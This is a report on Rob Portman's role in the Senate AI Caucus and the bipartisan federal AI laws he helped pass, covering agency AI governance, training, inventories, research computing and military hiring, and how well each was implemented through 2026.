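# Rob Portman and the Senate AI Caucus's bipartisan AI legislation

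## Who is Rob Portman, and why did he help found the Senate AI Caucus?

Rob Portman is a lawyer and Republican politician who represented Ohio in the US Senate from January 2011 to January 2023. In 2019 he and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, founded the Senate Artificial Intelligence Caucus, an informal group of senators interested in AI. Over the next four years Portman wrote or cosponsored a series of AI bills with Democrats, and Congress passed a good number of them, usually as small parts of much larger laws. Most of the bills dealt with how federal agencies use and buy AI, how they train their staff, what research they support and what they know about deepfakes. Those that passed were among the first AI laws Congress made, and federal agencies still work under some of them in 2026.

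Portman had spent decades in government before he took up AI. He worked in the White House Office of Legislative Affairs from 1989 to 1991 and won a special election to the House of Representatives in 1993, according to his entry in the Biographical Directory of the United States Congress, which appears in Infoplease's *Robert Jones (Rob) PORTMAN, Congress, OH (1955)*. He left the House in April 2005 to become US Trade Representative under President George W. Bush. From 2006 to 2007 he directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to federal agencies. Ohio voters elected him to the Senate in 2010 and again in 2016. He chaired its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, according to the Office of Senator Rob Portman's *Press Kit*. In February 2021 he became the senior Republican on the parent committee, Homeland Security and Governmental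 Affairs (HSGAC), according to his statement in The Village Reporter's *Portman Named Top Republican On Senate Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs Committee* (2021).

Two of those jobs bear directly on his AI work. Several of his AI laws give duties to OMB, which he had once run. HSGAC handles bills on how the federal government operates. Its chairman during Portman's last two years was Gary Peters of Michigan, a Democrat who had joined the AI Caucus at the start.

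### The launch in 2019

On February 11, 2019, President Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Initiative, which directed federal agencies to prioritize AI research and development. In the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich Statement On The American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2019), issued the same day, Heinrich welcomed the order and announced that he and Portman were forming the AI caucus. He announced its formal launch on March 12 in a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, and his office posted the news the next day as *Heinrich Announces Launch Of Artificial Intelligence Caucus In The U.S. Senate* (2019).

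Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Gary Peters and Republicans Cory Gardner of Colorado and Joni Ernst of Iowa joined the two founders, giving the caucus three members from each party. The trade news site MeriTalk reported at the time that a main goal was to connect members of Congress and their staff with AI experts in companies, universities and the executive branch. The House had had an AI caucus since 2017.

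Heinrich is an engineer, and his state is home to major national laboratories. He wanted to keep the country at the forefront of AI while maintaining "ethical, safety, and privacy standards". At the launch, Portman spoke in general terms, calling AI "a mix of promise and pitfall" and saying policymakers should be clear-eyed about it. He gave more specific reasons in January 2021, when he spoke to the federal technology outlet Nextgov for *New Session Sparks New Priorities for Senate AI Caucus*. He wanted researchers in the middle of the country to have the computing power that only a few places had, he wanted the United States to compete better in AI, and he was worried about deepfakes. A Senate aide who briefed the outlet alongside him named China as the competitor. Portman also thought the subject was unusually open to deals, because "there is no Republican or Democratic position on AI".

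### What a caucus can do

A caucus has no legal power over legislation. A Senate committee can hold official hearings, rewrite a bill and send it to the full chamber for a vote, and a caucus can do none of this. The Senate does not even keep a register of such groups, as Eckman (2023), in *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups*, explained for the Congressional Research Service, the office that does research for Congress. Senate groups have traditionally had no money of their own either, and have drawn on whatever staff and materials their members already have. (One exception is the Senate's narcotics caucus, which Congress created by law in 1985 and which has the status of a standing committee.)

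Eckman counted 75 informal groups in the Senate in 2021 and 2022. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who now leads the AI Caucus with Heinrich, belongs to more than thirty, including the Senate Motorcycle Caucus and the Senate RV Caucus, according to his office's *Caucus Membership*. Membership alone is therefore weak evidence of how much a senator does. Eckman summarized critics' arguments that the groups have become so numerous that few of them matter, that they compete with committees, and that they can give special interests undue attention.

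The arrangement was useful for AI, though, because a caucus can help where committee responsibilities are unclear or split, as Eckman noted. Responsibility for AI was split from the start, with bills on military training, agency software and research each going to a different committee. A caucus lets senators from all of these committees hear the same experts and trade drafts before anyone introduces a bill. Its leaders can also put pressure on agencies without passing a law. *Heinrich, Portman Urge National Science Foundation To Prioritize Safety And Ethics*, a release from Heinrich's office, describes a letter in which the two senators asked the foundation's director for research institutes devoted to AI ethics and safety, a request the director could refuse.

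### How a small bill becomes law

A single senator introduces each caucus bill as its sponsor, and cosponsors formally add their names in support. The Senate then refers the bill to a committee, where most bills stall for lack of time or interest. A bill that gets out of committee still needs time on the Senate floor, where a single determined opponent can delay it for days. Few leaders will give that much time to a bill that orders a report on deepfakes.

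So the sponsor looks for a larger bill that Congress is almost certain to pass. The usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy law that Congress has passed every year since the early 1960s. The other is the big annual spending law, often called an omnibus. The Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, a plan for a national AI research strategy, shows how this works:

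1. Heinrich introduced it in 2019 as a separate bill, S. 1558.
2. He then filed the same text as an amendment to the NDAA for fiscal year 2020, with Portman and Schatz as cosponsors. It carried $2.2 billion over five years, according to *Heinrich Files Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as Amendment to Defense Bill*, another of his office's releases.
3. That attempt failed, and the senators tried again with the next year's NDAA. Over many months the caucus worked on the text with the House Science Committee, which had its own ideas.
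4. House and Senate negotiators settled on a single version of the whole defense bill, AI sections included, and each chamber voted on the package.
5. Trump vetoed it for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. Congress overrode the veto, and the AI sections became law along with everything else.

The aide who spoke to Nextgov called this reliance on giant bills partly a "symptom of gridlock", but also thought the defense bill was a reasonable place for measures related to national security. Using large packages makes it harder to judge support for the AI provisions, because no senator cast a final vote on them alone. A provision usually gets into the package because the leaders of the relevant committees, from both parties, do not object to it, which is weaker than active support. Portman's claim that AI had no party positions may well have been right in 2021, but the passage of these laws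 is only modest evidence for it.

The method also makes credit hard to assign. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on Senator Martin Heinrich's website, calls the AI Initiative Act "my" act, while the letter to the National Science Foundation describes it as a bill that Portman and Heinrich introduced. Announcements of the AI in Government Act, which covers agencies' own use of AI, cause similar confusion. When four senators introduced it in 2019, the Data Coalition, an advocacy group for open government data, named Portman first in its statement, although Schatz was the sponsor and Portman a cosponsor. Portman may still have done a lot, since cosponsors sometimes write large parts of a bill and Republican support mattered a lot in a Republican Senate. Assigning credit for each law requires knowing who sponsored the original bill, who cosponsored it, and how much of its wording survived the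 negotiations. Nextgov was careful on the last point and wrote that the defense law contained "versions" of four of the bills.

### Where the proposals came from

The caucus had no staff or budget, so it took many of its ideas from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress created this temporary commission in 2018, through the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, to study how the United States could advance AI and how the government could use it better. The commission published its final report in 2021.

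The caucus could turn the commission's recommendations into bills with little change. The law that set up a task force to plan shared computing for researchers and the AI training provisions for the military both came partly from an NSCAI report. In 2021 Heinrich and Portman announced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Transparency Act, which they wrote to carry out recommendations from the final report (*Heinrich, Portman Announce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Bills*). In 2025, well after the commission had ended, Heinrich and Rounds reintroduced another of its proposals, a program called MedShield that would use AI to prepare for pandemics (*Heinrich Reintroduces Legislation to Leverage AI For Pandemic Preparedness and Response*).

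### Eight laws, or fifteen

Portman told Nextgov in January 2021 that eight of the caucus's bills had become law in 2020, although those inside the defense law took effect on January 1, 2021, the day the Senate completed the veto override. An aide added that Portman had helped write and put forward 11 pieces of AI legislation since the caucus began. On its website, *Artificial Intelligence Caucus*, the caucus now credits itself with 15 bills that have become law since 2019.

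These are counts of bills, including bills enacted only as sections of a larger law. Five of the laws that the caucus lists, among them the AI Initiative Act and the AI in Government Act, were enacted as parts of two statutes, the NDAA for fiscal year 2021 and the spending law of December 2020. The Deepfake Report Act is a single section of the NDAA. The bills also differ greatly in scope. One set up a research effort across the whole government, and another ordered a series of reports. A bill counts once it becomes law, whether or not any agency later does what it requires.

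The total also seems to have stopped growing. It was already 15 in September 2023, when Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* appeared. Most likely, the caucus has had few or no new laws to add since Portman's time. Its website lists Jon Husted of Ohio, who joined the Senate in January 2025, so somebody has edited the page since then without changing the number. The number may still be out of date, because the page also lists Mitt Romney and Mike Braun, who both left the Senate that month.

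### The caucus after Portman

Portman did not run again in 2022, and Rounds, whose main interest was defense, replaced him as co-chair. Membership kept rising, from eight in January 2021 to 14 in September 2023, and the website now lists 17, or 15 without Romney and Braun. According to *Heinrich named leader in TIME AI 100*, published by his office, Heinrich has recalled that colleagues began asking him what the AI Caucus was after ChatGPT appeared.

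The caucus did not become the center of the Senate's work on AI, despite the new interest. In 2023 the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, set up his own group of four to draft AI legislation. Heinrich and Rounds were in it, which gave the caucus influence, but Schumer ran the group and expected the committees to supply the bills. Portman, who had left office but still gave the Senate his views on AI policy, praised the group as the way Congress should work, but told Bloomberg Government, "I can't say that it's normal."

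In 2026 the co-chairs are still writing bills much like the early ones. On July 15 Rounds introduced the U.S. Congress' *Homestake AI Act of 2026* (2026) with Heinrich, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. The bill would use AI and special datasets to speed up research on cancer, dementia and other diseases, according to Ripon Advance's *Rounds sponsors bipartisan Homestake AI Act to speed cures for myriad diseases* (2026). In April the two senators and fellow members Todd Young and Cory Booker reintroduced a bill to give shared research computing a permanent legal basis, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young (2026).

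The harder negotiations, over safety rules for AI companies, have taken place outside the caucus. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, was negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and neither is listed as a caucus member. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that their talks had stalled by late September. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, started a separate AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. George Whitesides, one of its chairs, said most existing House groups either educate members or write bills within one party, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*. His group wants to refine bills and get them to the floor, which is roughly what Portman and Heinrich did in 2020.

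Some members of the Senate caucus now want a stronger body. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called in September for a bipartisan select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked for one too after the Democrats won control of Congress in November. He wrote to the two candidates for majority leader on November 19 that the Senate was moving too slowly and that such a committee should have "power and resources" (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, 2026). One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, responded with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

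## What did his laws require of the government's own use of AI, and was it done?

Three of Portman's laws deal with how federal agencies buy and use AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 ordered the White House to write AI guidance for every agency. The AI Training Act of October 2022 set up a course for staff who buy technology. The Advancing American AI Act, passed two months later, called for safeguards in AI contracts and public lists of agencies' AI uses. Much of this has happened, but the White House guidance, the central piece, came two and a half years late, and the lists still leave out a lot of information about the riskiest uses.

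### The AI in Government Act

Congress enacted the *AI in Government Act of 2020*, Schatz's bill with Portman as a cosponsor, on December 27, 2020, as part of that month's spending law. It gave work to three offices:

- The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles shared services and purchasing for the rest of the government, had to run an AI Center of Excellence. The center would bring agencies together with companies and academics, publish information about agencies' AI projects and give advice on buying AI.
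- OMB had 270 days to send every agency a memo on AI. It had to cover which officials were responsible for AI, how to remove barriers to using it while protecting civil liberties, and how to find and reduce discrimination. Each agency then had 180 days to post a plan for following the memo, or a statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to.
- The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, had 18 months to create or update a job classification for AI work. It also had to estimate how many AI staff each agency had and would need.

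The Act's wording was mild. Congress told OMB to "recommend approaches" and "identify best practices", and set no penalty for missing a deadline. The Act also provided no money, and GSA was to staff the center, as far as it could, with people it already had or could borrow.

### What Stanford researchers found in 2022

Almost two years later, most of this work had not appeared. In December 2022, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reported that researchers could verify that fewer than 40 percent of the requirements they checked had been implemented. That figure covers the Act and two of Trump's executive orders, a 2019 order on American leadership in AI and a December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government.

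The full study, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, gives separate figures for the Act. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) split the three documents into 45 requirements, one for each thing an official had to do. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence on each requirement and marked it as implemented, not implemented or unknown. Where the wording was vague, they gave agencies the benefit of the doubt. Their detailed counts add up to 12 of the 45 requirements implemented, or about 27 percent.

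The Act did worse than the average. Of its six requirements, Lawrence and colleagues found that the government had implemented one and failed to implement four, and they could not tell about the last. The four failures were all the requirements with deadlines: OMB's memo, the agency plans, the job classification with its staffing estimates, and an early plan that OPM owed Congress. (One summary table in the paper has its headings swapped and seems to show the Act as two-thirds implemented. The text and appendix show the opposite.)

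Six is a small number, and the failures were connected. Agencies could not plan how to follow a memo that OMB had not written, so the four missed deadlines resulted from failures at two offices, OMB and OPM. The one success is also weaker than it looks, because GSA apparently had its center before Congress gave it a legal footing. The researchers' evidence that GSA had set up the center is a *Forbes* article from August 2020, four months before the Act passed. The study relied on public information and may have missed internal work, but this matters little for a memo to every agency and for plans that agencies had to post online.

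### Why so little happened

Lawrence and colleagues mostly blamed agencies' shortage of staff, technical expertise and committed leadership. They also blamed the two executive orders for leaving it unclear which agencies they covered and what counted as AI. The results were sometimes strange. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan on regulating AI. Customs and Border Protection's facial recognition system for travelers had a public website but was missing from the official list of AI uses.

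Vagueness explains less in the case of the Act, because Congress had specified the responsible official, the deadline and the contents of the memo. Two other explanations in the paper fit better. Agencies may neglect duties that nobody enforces, and they may not take a policy seriously if it arrives at the end of a presidency. The researchers made the second point about the executive orders, but it also fits the Act, which became law less than a month before Trump left office, so nearly all of the work fell to the Biden administration.

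Progress after the white paper also suggests that attention mattered as much as capacity. By the time the full study appeared in August 2023, eight more agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Transportation, had posted a list of AI uses or an explanation. They probably hadn't hired many AI experts in eight months. It is more likely that someone senior had asked for the list.

### The memo arrives

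OMB's memo was due on September 23, 2021. In May 2023 the White House promised a draft for that summer, and OMB published one on November 1, two days after President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. The final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, is usually known as M-24-10. It came out on March 28, 2024, two and a half years late and sixteen months after ChatGPT's public release.

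The timing suggests that Biden's order did more than the Act to get the memo finished. The order also made the memo stronger. OMB told each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, apply minimum safeguards to AI that affected people's rights or safety, and stop using any such system that did not meet them.

One member of the public questioned whether OMB had the power to impose these requirements. OMB replied to more than 200 comments on the draft in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), where it cited both of Portman's laws on agency AI use. It relied on the 2020 Act's order to write a memo and on a clause in the 2022 Act that let it address "any other issue or concern" about appropriate use. The commenter had a point, since the first law asks mainly for advice and the clause in the second is in a subsection mostly about contracts. OMB also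 cited its much older authority to set binding policy on government information technology, which is probably a stronger legal basis.

The Act mattered more in 2025, after Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order. On April 3, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), and wrote in a footnote that the AI in Government Act "required the issuance of this memorandum". The new memo pushes agencies much harder to adopt AI, but it keeps the chief AI officers, the agency plans, the public lists and the duty to stop using high-impact AI that lacks the minimum safeguards. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* gives a similar assessment. Trump's first-term orders had taken a similar approach, so he might have kept most of these requirements even without the Act. But he could not revoke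 the duty to issue a memo on his own, because it came from Congress.

### The plans, the center and the staff

Agencies did much better with the plans once they had a memo to follow. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) checked agency websites up to October 20, 2024. Of 35 large agencies, 86 percent had posted a plan or a statement that they did not use AI. All 24 major departments and agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had done so, though five were a little late.

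Stanford HAI compared this with the 12 percent of agencies that had posted plans in 2022. The 2022 figure covers a different kind of plan, on how agencies would regulate AI, and a different group of 41 agencies. The improvement looks real, but the two figures don't measure its size. Compliance was much lower outside the big agencies, and only 55 of the 266 agencies studied had posted anything. Money and staff were still short. About 65 percent of agencies had not asked for specific AI funding for 2025, and 89 percent of the publicly named chief AI officers held the job on top of another one.

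The section of the Act that created GSA's center expired on December 27, 2025, under its five-year sunset clause. This probably changes little in practice, because GSA can choose to continue the work. It was still doing similar work in 2026, when Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* praised its AI training and its shared software deals. But GSA could now close the center or merge it into something else without violating the Act.

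The government is still far from the staffing goal. Brookings counted more than 56,000 federal listings for technical jobs since 2016, and just under 3 percent mentioned AI skills, though the share had risen to about 8 percent in 2024. From the start of 2025 to April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

### The AI Training Act

Peters and Portman sponsored the other two laws. Only the AI Training Act, of the three, passed as its own bill. The Senate approved it in December 2021 and the House in September 2022, and Biden signed it on October 17, 2022.

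The *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022) gave OMB a year to provide an AI course, which it must offer at least annually and update every two years. The course must explain how AI works, how it can benefit the government, what risks it poses (including discrimination and threats to privacy), how to reduce those risks, and where the technology is heading. It is for employees who handle contracts, manage programs, estimate costs, run logistics, or develop or test systems, and agency heads can add others. The law does not cover the Defense Department or the National Nuclear Security Administration, and the caucus addressed military training in other bills.

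OMB and GSA offer the annual training across the government, and OMB pointed agencies to it in M-25-21, citing the Act. Congress told OMB to have a way of measuring participation and collecting feedback, but did not tell it to publish the results or require any employee to attend. OMB could therefore meet every requirement even if few buyers took the course. Brookings found that busy staff have little incentive to take GSA's training. The law lasts until October 17, 2032, so there is time to fix this.

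### The Advancing American AI Act

The *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act*, Portman's last big law on agency AI, passed on December 23, 2022, less than two weeks before he left the Senate. The act, sections 7221 to 7228 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2023, directed OMB to consider the NSCAI's recommended practices when writing the AI memo, which was already fifteen months overdue.

The Act gave OMB a year to work out how to put safeguards into AI contracts. OMB had to protect privacy and civil rights, address who owns the data a contractor handles, and consider how to secure training data and algorithms against tampering. It issued a memo on buying AI on September 24, 2024, nine months after the deadline, according to Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-24-18 Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. OMB then revised its guidance in M-25-22, which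 the White House (2025) announced together with M-25-21. In M-25-21, OMB advised agencies to keep sufficient rights to government data and to consider stopping vendors from training commercial products on it without permission.

The contract rules have a gap that has grown since 2022. The Act's definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with AI inside them, such as word processors. This sensibly avoided paperwork when a word processor's AI mostly corrected spelling, but ordinary office software can now include a powerful language model.

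A third part of the Act ordered four pilot projects, each using AI to combine data that agencies kept in separate systems. At least one had to deal with supply chains or logistics, and at least one with problems such as fraud, improper payments or repetitive analysis. Congress wanted the pilots to start within a year and all four to have working AI within three years. But it asked OMB only to brief congressional committees on the results, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether this part of the law was carried out.

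### The public lists of AI uses

The best-known part of the Act requires agencies to keep AI use case inventories, which list their uses of AI, and to publish them, with exceptions. Trump's order of December 2020 had already required these inventories, with poor results. Lawrence and colleagues found that 23 of 49 agencies and sub-agencies known to use AI had not published one.

Congress put the requirement into law for five years, so a president could no longer end it alone during that time. Both of Portman's laws also cover independent regulators, which Trump's order had exempted. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory*, last updated in February 2026, is one result. The Act exempts the intelligence agencies entirely and the Defense Department from the inventories, so the public lists leave out most of the government's military and spying uses.

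The early lists were poor. GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies and told 15 agencies to fix theirs. The latest lists, for 2025, came out late. Agencies were supposed to post them by December 2, according to guidance obtained by FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, but the original deadline for sending them to OMB fell during a government shutdown. EPA, for example, posted its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* on February 10, 2026. OMB published the combined list on April 14.

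The 2025 federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses from 56 agencies, up 105 percent from 1,757 the year before. Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), which also gives the totals for both years. Brookings put the increase at 69 percent because it started from a higher count for 2024. Neither figure is a reliable measure of growth in AI use. NASA alone went from about 18 uses to 425, which accounts for at least a fifth of the increase. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the rise probably came from both better reporting and new uses, as well as from NASA.

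The lists are weakest where they would be most useful, on AI that affects people's lives. M-24-10 required agencies to flag AI that controlled or significantly influenced decisions about people's rights or safety. M-25-21 narrowed this to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for such decisions. Among the more than 1,000 uses Brookings could match across the two years, 85 percent of those flagged in 2024 were still flagged in 2025. Agencies removed the flag from 32 uses, including nine in Justice Department law enforcement. One of the downgraded systems helps FBI field offices sort threats.

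Agencies labeled 445 uses as high-impact in 2025. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of those already in operation lacked some of the required information about testing, monitoring, appeals or other safeguards. Timing may explain part of this, since agencies had until April 2026 to document the minimum safeguards and most likely wrote their lists before then. But in September 2026, after that deadline, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration told the agency that it needed an AI governance board and better classification of its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). M-25-21 had required large agencies to set up such a board by July 2025.

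### What ends in 2027

Congress wrote an end date into most of these duties. Several run out within about two months of each other, starting in December 2027.

| Duty | Ends | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| GSA's AI center | December 27, 2025 (already lapsed) | GSA's own choice to continue |
| Contract safeguards | December 23, 2027 | OMB's memo on buying AI |
| Four pilot projects | December 23, 2027 | Whatever the agencies choose to keep |
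| Use case inventories | Between December 2027 and February 2028, depending on when the five years began | Trump's 2020 order and M-25-21 |
| Training for buyers | October 17, 2032 | Training that agencies choose to offer |
| Updates to OMB's memo, and agency plans | 2036 | OMB's general authority over information technology |

The last date is a result of the delay, because the Act requires updates for a set number of years after the first memo. If that memo had been issued on time, the requirement would have ended in 2033.

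The inventories are most at risk. They would probably continue at first, because the 2020 order and M-25-21 both require them, but the president could revoke the order and OMB could rewrite the memo without Congress's approval. The requirement would be weaker still for independent regulators, which the order does not cover. The Federal Reserve cites the AI in Government Act as the basis for its list, and under that reading the duty would last until 2036. But the Act calls for agency plans and does not mention inventories, so another regulator could reasonably decide that it no longer had to publish one.

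## What did his research, military and deepfake bills achieve?

Portman's bills on research, the military and deepfakes mostly led to committees, plans, training and reports. The most visible result is a national program that gives researchers access to AI computing. It had supported more than 800 projects by September 2026, although the law Portman helped write only ordered a plan for it. His military bills changed some hiring and training rules. Congress agreed to study deepfakes, but the full Senate never voted on his proposal to start work on a solution.

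### The research law

The *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*, which Heinrich introduced in the U.S. Senate with Portman and Schatz on May 21, 2019, proposed $2.2 billion in funding. The Department of Energy would get $1.5 billion for AI research, the National Science Foundation (NSF) would get $500 million for up to five research and education centers, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would get $200 million.

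Some of the ideas came from the House even at this stage. Six weeks earlier, Daniel Lipinski and Tom Reed had introduced *H.R. 2202* (2019) in the U.S. House of Representatives, with nearly the same statement of purpose as the Senate bill. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* described the Senate bill as a companion to a House bill with "minor modifications".

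The version that passed also came from the House. Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, who led the House Science Committee, introduced their own initiative bill in March 2020, and Kendra Horn of Oklahoma got an amendment based on it into the House defense bill, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage* (2020). The Senate's defense bill had no similar provision, and Senate negotiators accepted the House's with changes. The law firm DLA Piper (2020) found that the result drew heavily on both the Johnson-Lucas bill and Heinrich's.

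Most of the 2019 structure survived in the law, the National AI Initiative Act:

| Part | 2019 bill | Law |
|---|---|---|
| White House office | Coordinates and does outreach | Kept, with similar duties |
| Committee of federal agencies | Writes five-year plans | Kept; must update its plan at least every three years |
| Outside advisers | NSF appoints them; at most half from the AI industry | Commerce Department appoints them; no limit on industry members |
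| Workforce study | By a federally funded research center | By the National Academies |
| Research centers | Up to five through NSF and five through Energy | A network of institutes with no fixed number |
| Money over five years | $2.2 billion | $4.8 billion for NSF and $1.15 billion for Energy |

The final law also added requirements that NIST write a framework for managing AI risks, which it published in January 2023, and that the outside advisers cover law enforcement's use of AI. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) lists "progress toward artificial general intelligence" among the advisers' subjects, which was an unusual topic for Congress to raise in 2020.

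The law authorized more money than the 2019 bill proposed, but annual spending laws decide how much each agency gets. *Final Agreement Reached on the National Defense Authorization Act*, from the mechanical engineers' society ASME, described the planned rise in NSF funding as a recommendation to the lawmakers who write those spending laws. The totals are also hard to compare. The 2019 bill specified funding for new NSF centers, while the law's much larger NSF figure covers AI research and education in general, including work through existing programs. The Energy Department's authorization fell by about $350 million. The overall increase is therefore weak evidence that the caucus won more money for research.

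The law gives the new White House office a smaller role than Portman described when he told Nextgov it would be "at the center of developing our national AI strategy". A committee of agencies writes the strategic plan, and the office provides technical and administrative support. The think tank CNAS (2020) called the law the closest thing to a national AI strategy that Congress had formally endorsed. That was probably true then, though most of the law sets up the people and procedures for making a strategy. The initiative runs until January 1, 2031, and members of Congress are still trying to build on it. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill to add a center for AI research and evaluation (WTFVote, *To amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, 2026).

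The initiative became law as part of the defense bill that Congress passed over President Trump's veto. The House overrode him by 322 to 87 on December 28, 2020, and the Senate did so by 81 to 13 on New Year's Day, a vote covered in Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021). Portman later said that Trump had signed the initiative, an easy mistake to make because Trump had signed the spending law containing the AI in Government Act a few days before the Senate vote, and his administration announced the new AI office shortly before he left office.

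### From a task force to shared computing

Portman can claim more credit for the part of the law on shared computing, because he sponsored the original Senate bill, the *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020*. He introduced it with Heinrich on June 4, 2020. Anna Eshoo, Anthony Gonzalez and Mikie Sherrill introduced a House version the same day, according to Tiedrich and Yoon's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Create National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2020). The House also included the proposal in its defense bill, according to CSET's *Congress Advances Plethora of S&T Provisions in NDAA*.

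The law created a task force to study whether the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a planned system of shared computing power and data, was feasible and advisable. It did not create the NAIRR itself. The task force had 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organizations. They had to write a plan covering who would run the NAIRR, what computing and data it would offer, how to protect security and civil liberties, and how to pay for it. The task force would shut down 90 days after its final report.

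ETCentric's *Government Establishes Task Force to Promote AI Innovation* describes how the Biden administration formed the task force. The task force delivered its plan in January 2023, the month Portman left the Senate. Congress did not pass a law to carry out the plan. Instead, Biden directed NSF in his 2023 executive order on AI to start a pilot, which opened in January 2024 with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft.

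The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). NSF had already begun seeking a long-term operator through its *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). On September 1, 2026, it announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would run a new operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, under an award that Bruch reported in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026) as worth $35 million over five years. The center will run a single user website, provide training, coordinate the organizations that supply computing and data, and move suitable parts of the pilot into a lasting program. The award seems to fund operations more than new supercomputers, so researchers will still depend on what agencies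 and companies contribute.

NSF credits the pilot with more than 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners. Bruch counts about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states. That spread fits Portman's hopes for researchers in the middle of the country. But the counts don't include how much computing each team received, so they aren't enough to tell whether the gap has narrowed much.

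The NAIRR still has no permanent basis in law, so NSF could shrink or close it on its own. The bill Heinrich and Rounds reintroduced in April would give it that basis. The Trump administration has supported the NAIRR so far and included it in its AI Action Plan. But NSF began canceling large numbers of research grants in April 2025, including some on AI, so the NAIRR is not very secure while it depends on the agency's current priorities.

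### Military hiring and training

The caucus's military bills were meant to help the armed forces find, hire and promote people who understood software, which they had trouble doing. Heinrich and Portman proposed the first, the Armed Forces Digital Advantage Act, in 2019, before the NSCAI had published any recommendations. Congress put a version of it in the NDAA for fiscal year 2020. That version made it Defense Department policy to recruit and keep people with digital skills, and let the services create career tracks for them.

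The Artificial Intelligence for the Armed Forces Act of June 2020 did come from the commission, which had made the relevant recommendations that March. Heinrich was the sponsor and Portman a cosponsor. Ripon Advance described four main changes in the bill:

- The department would train and certify its human resources staff to recruit AI and cyber professionals.
- It would issue guidance on making better use of direct hiring, which lets agencies skip some of the usual federal hiring steps.
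- Generals with two or more stars could waive some qualification standards for applicants with exceptional AI skills.
- The aptitude test for military recruits would include a section on computational skills.

The NDAA for fiscal year 2021 included versions of at least the staff training and the new test. The test is perhaps the most interesting idea, because it could find talented recruits who had never studied computer science. None of the changes guaranteed more AI specialists, though, since better tests and faster hiring don't help much if good candidates take higher-paying jobs elsewhere.

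In 2021 the two senators followed with the Artificial Intelligence for the Military Act, which took up more of the NSCAI's workforce recommendations. It aimed to teach AI to people already in the military, especially junior officers and senior leaders. The NDAA for fiscal year 2022 covered much of the leadership part by requiring courses on emerging technologies for new generals, admirals and senior civilian officials.

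Portman also worked on the military's AI systems. With Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, he proposed a pilot program of Defense Department data libraries that private companies could use to build AI tools. *Rosen, Portman Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Strengthen America’s Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, from Rosen's office, describes the proposal, which was another NSCAI idea. The 2022 defense law authorized a similar pilot. He also backed an amendment requiring the department to brief Congress on explainable AI, meaning systems whose decisions people can understand. As autonomous systems spread, he told the Scioto Post, "we also should understand why those systems make the decisions they do". The goal is reasonable, but a briefing is a very small step toward it.

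### Safety, ethics and independent review

Heinrich and Portman's most ambitious proposal on AI risks was the Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Transparency Act, which they announced in 2021 together with the military training bill. The Office of Senator Martin Heinrich listed five parts:

1. The Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies would each get a chief digital recruiting officer.
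2. The Defense Department would get a $50 million pilot fund for developing promising AI prototypes.
3. The department would also plan what it needed to build, test and update AI at scale.
4. Congress would state its view that NSF should make AI safety and AI ethics focus areas for new research institutes.
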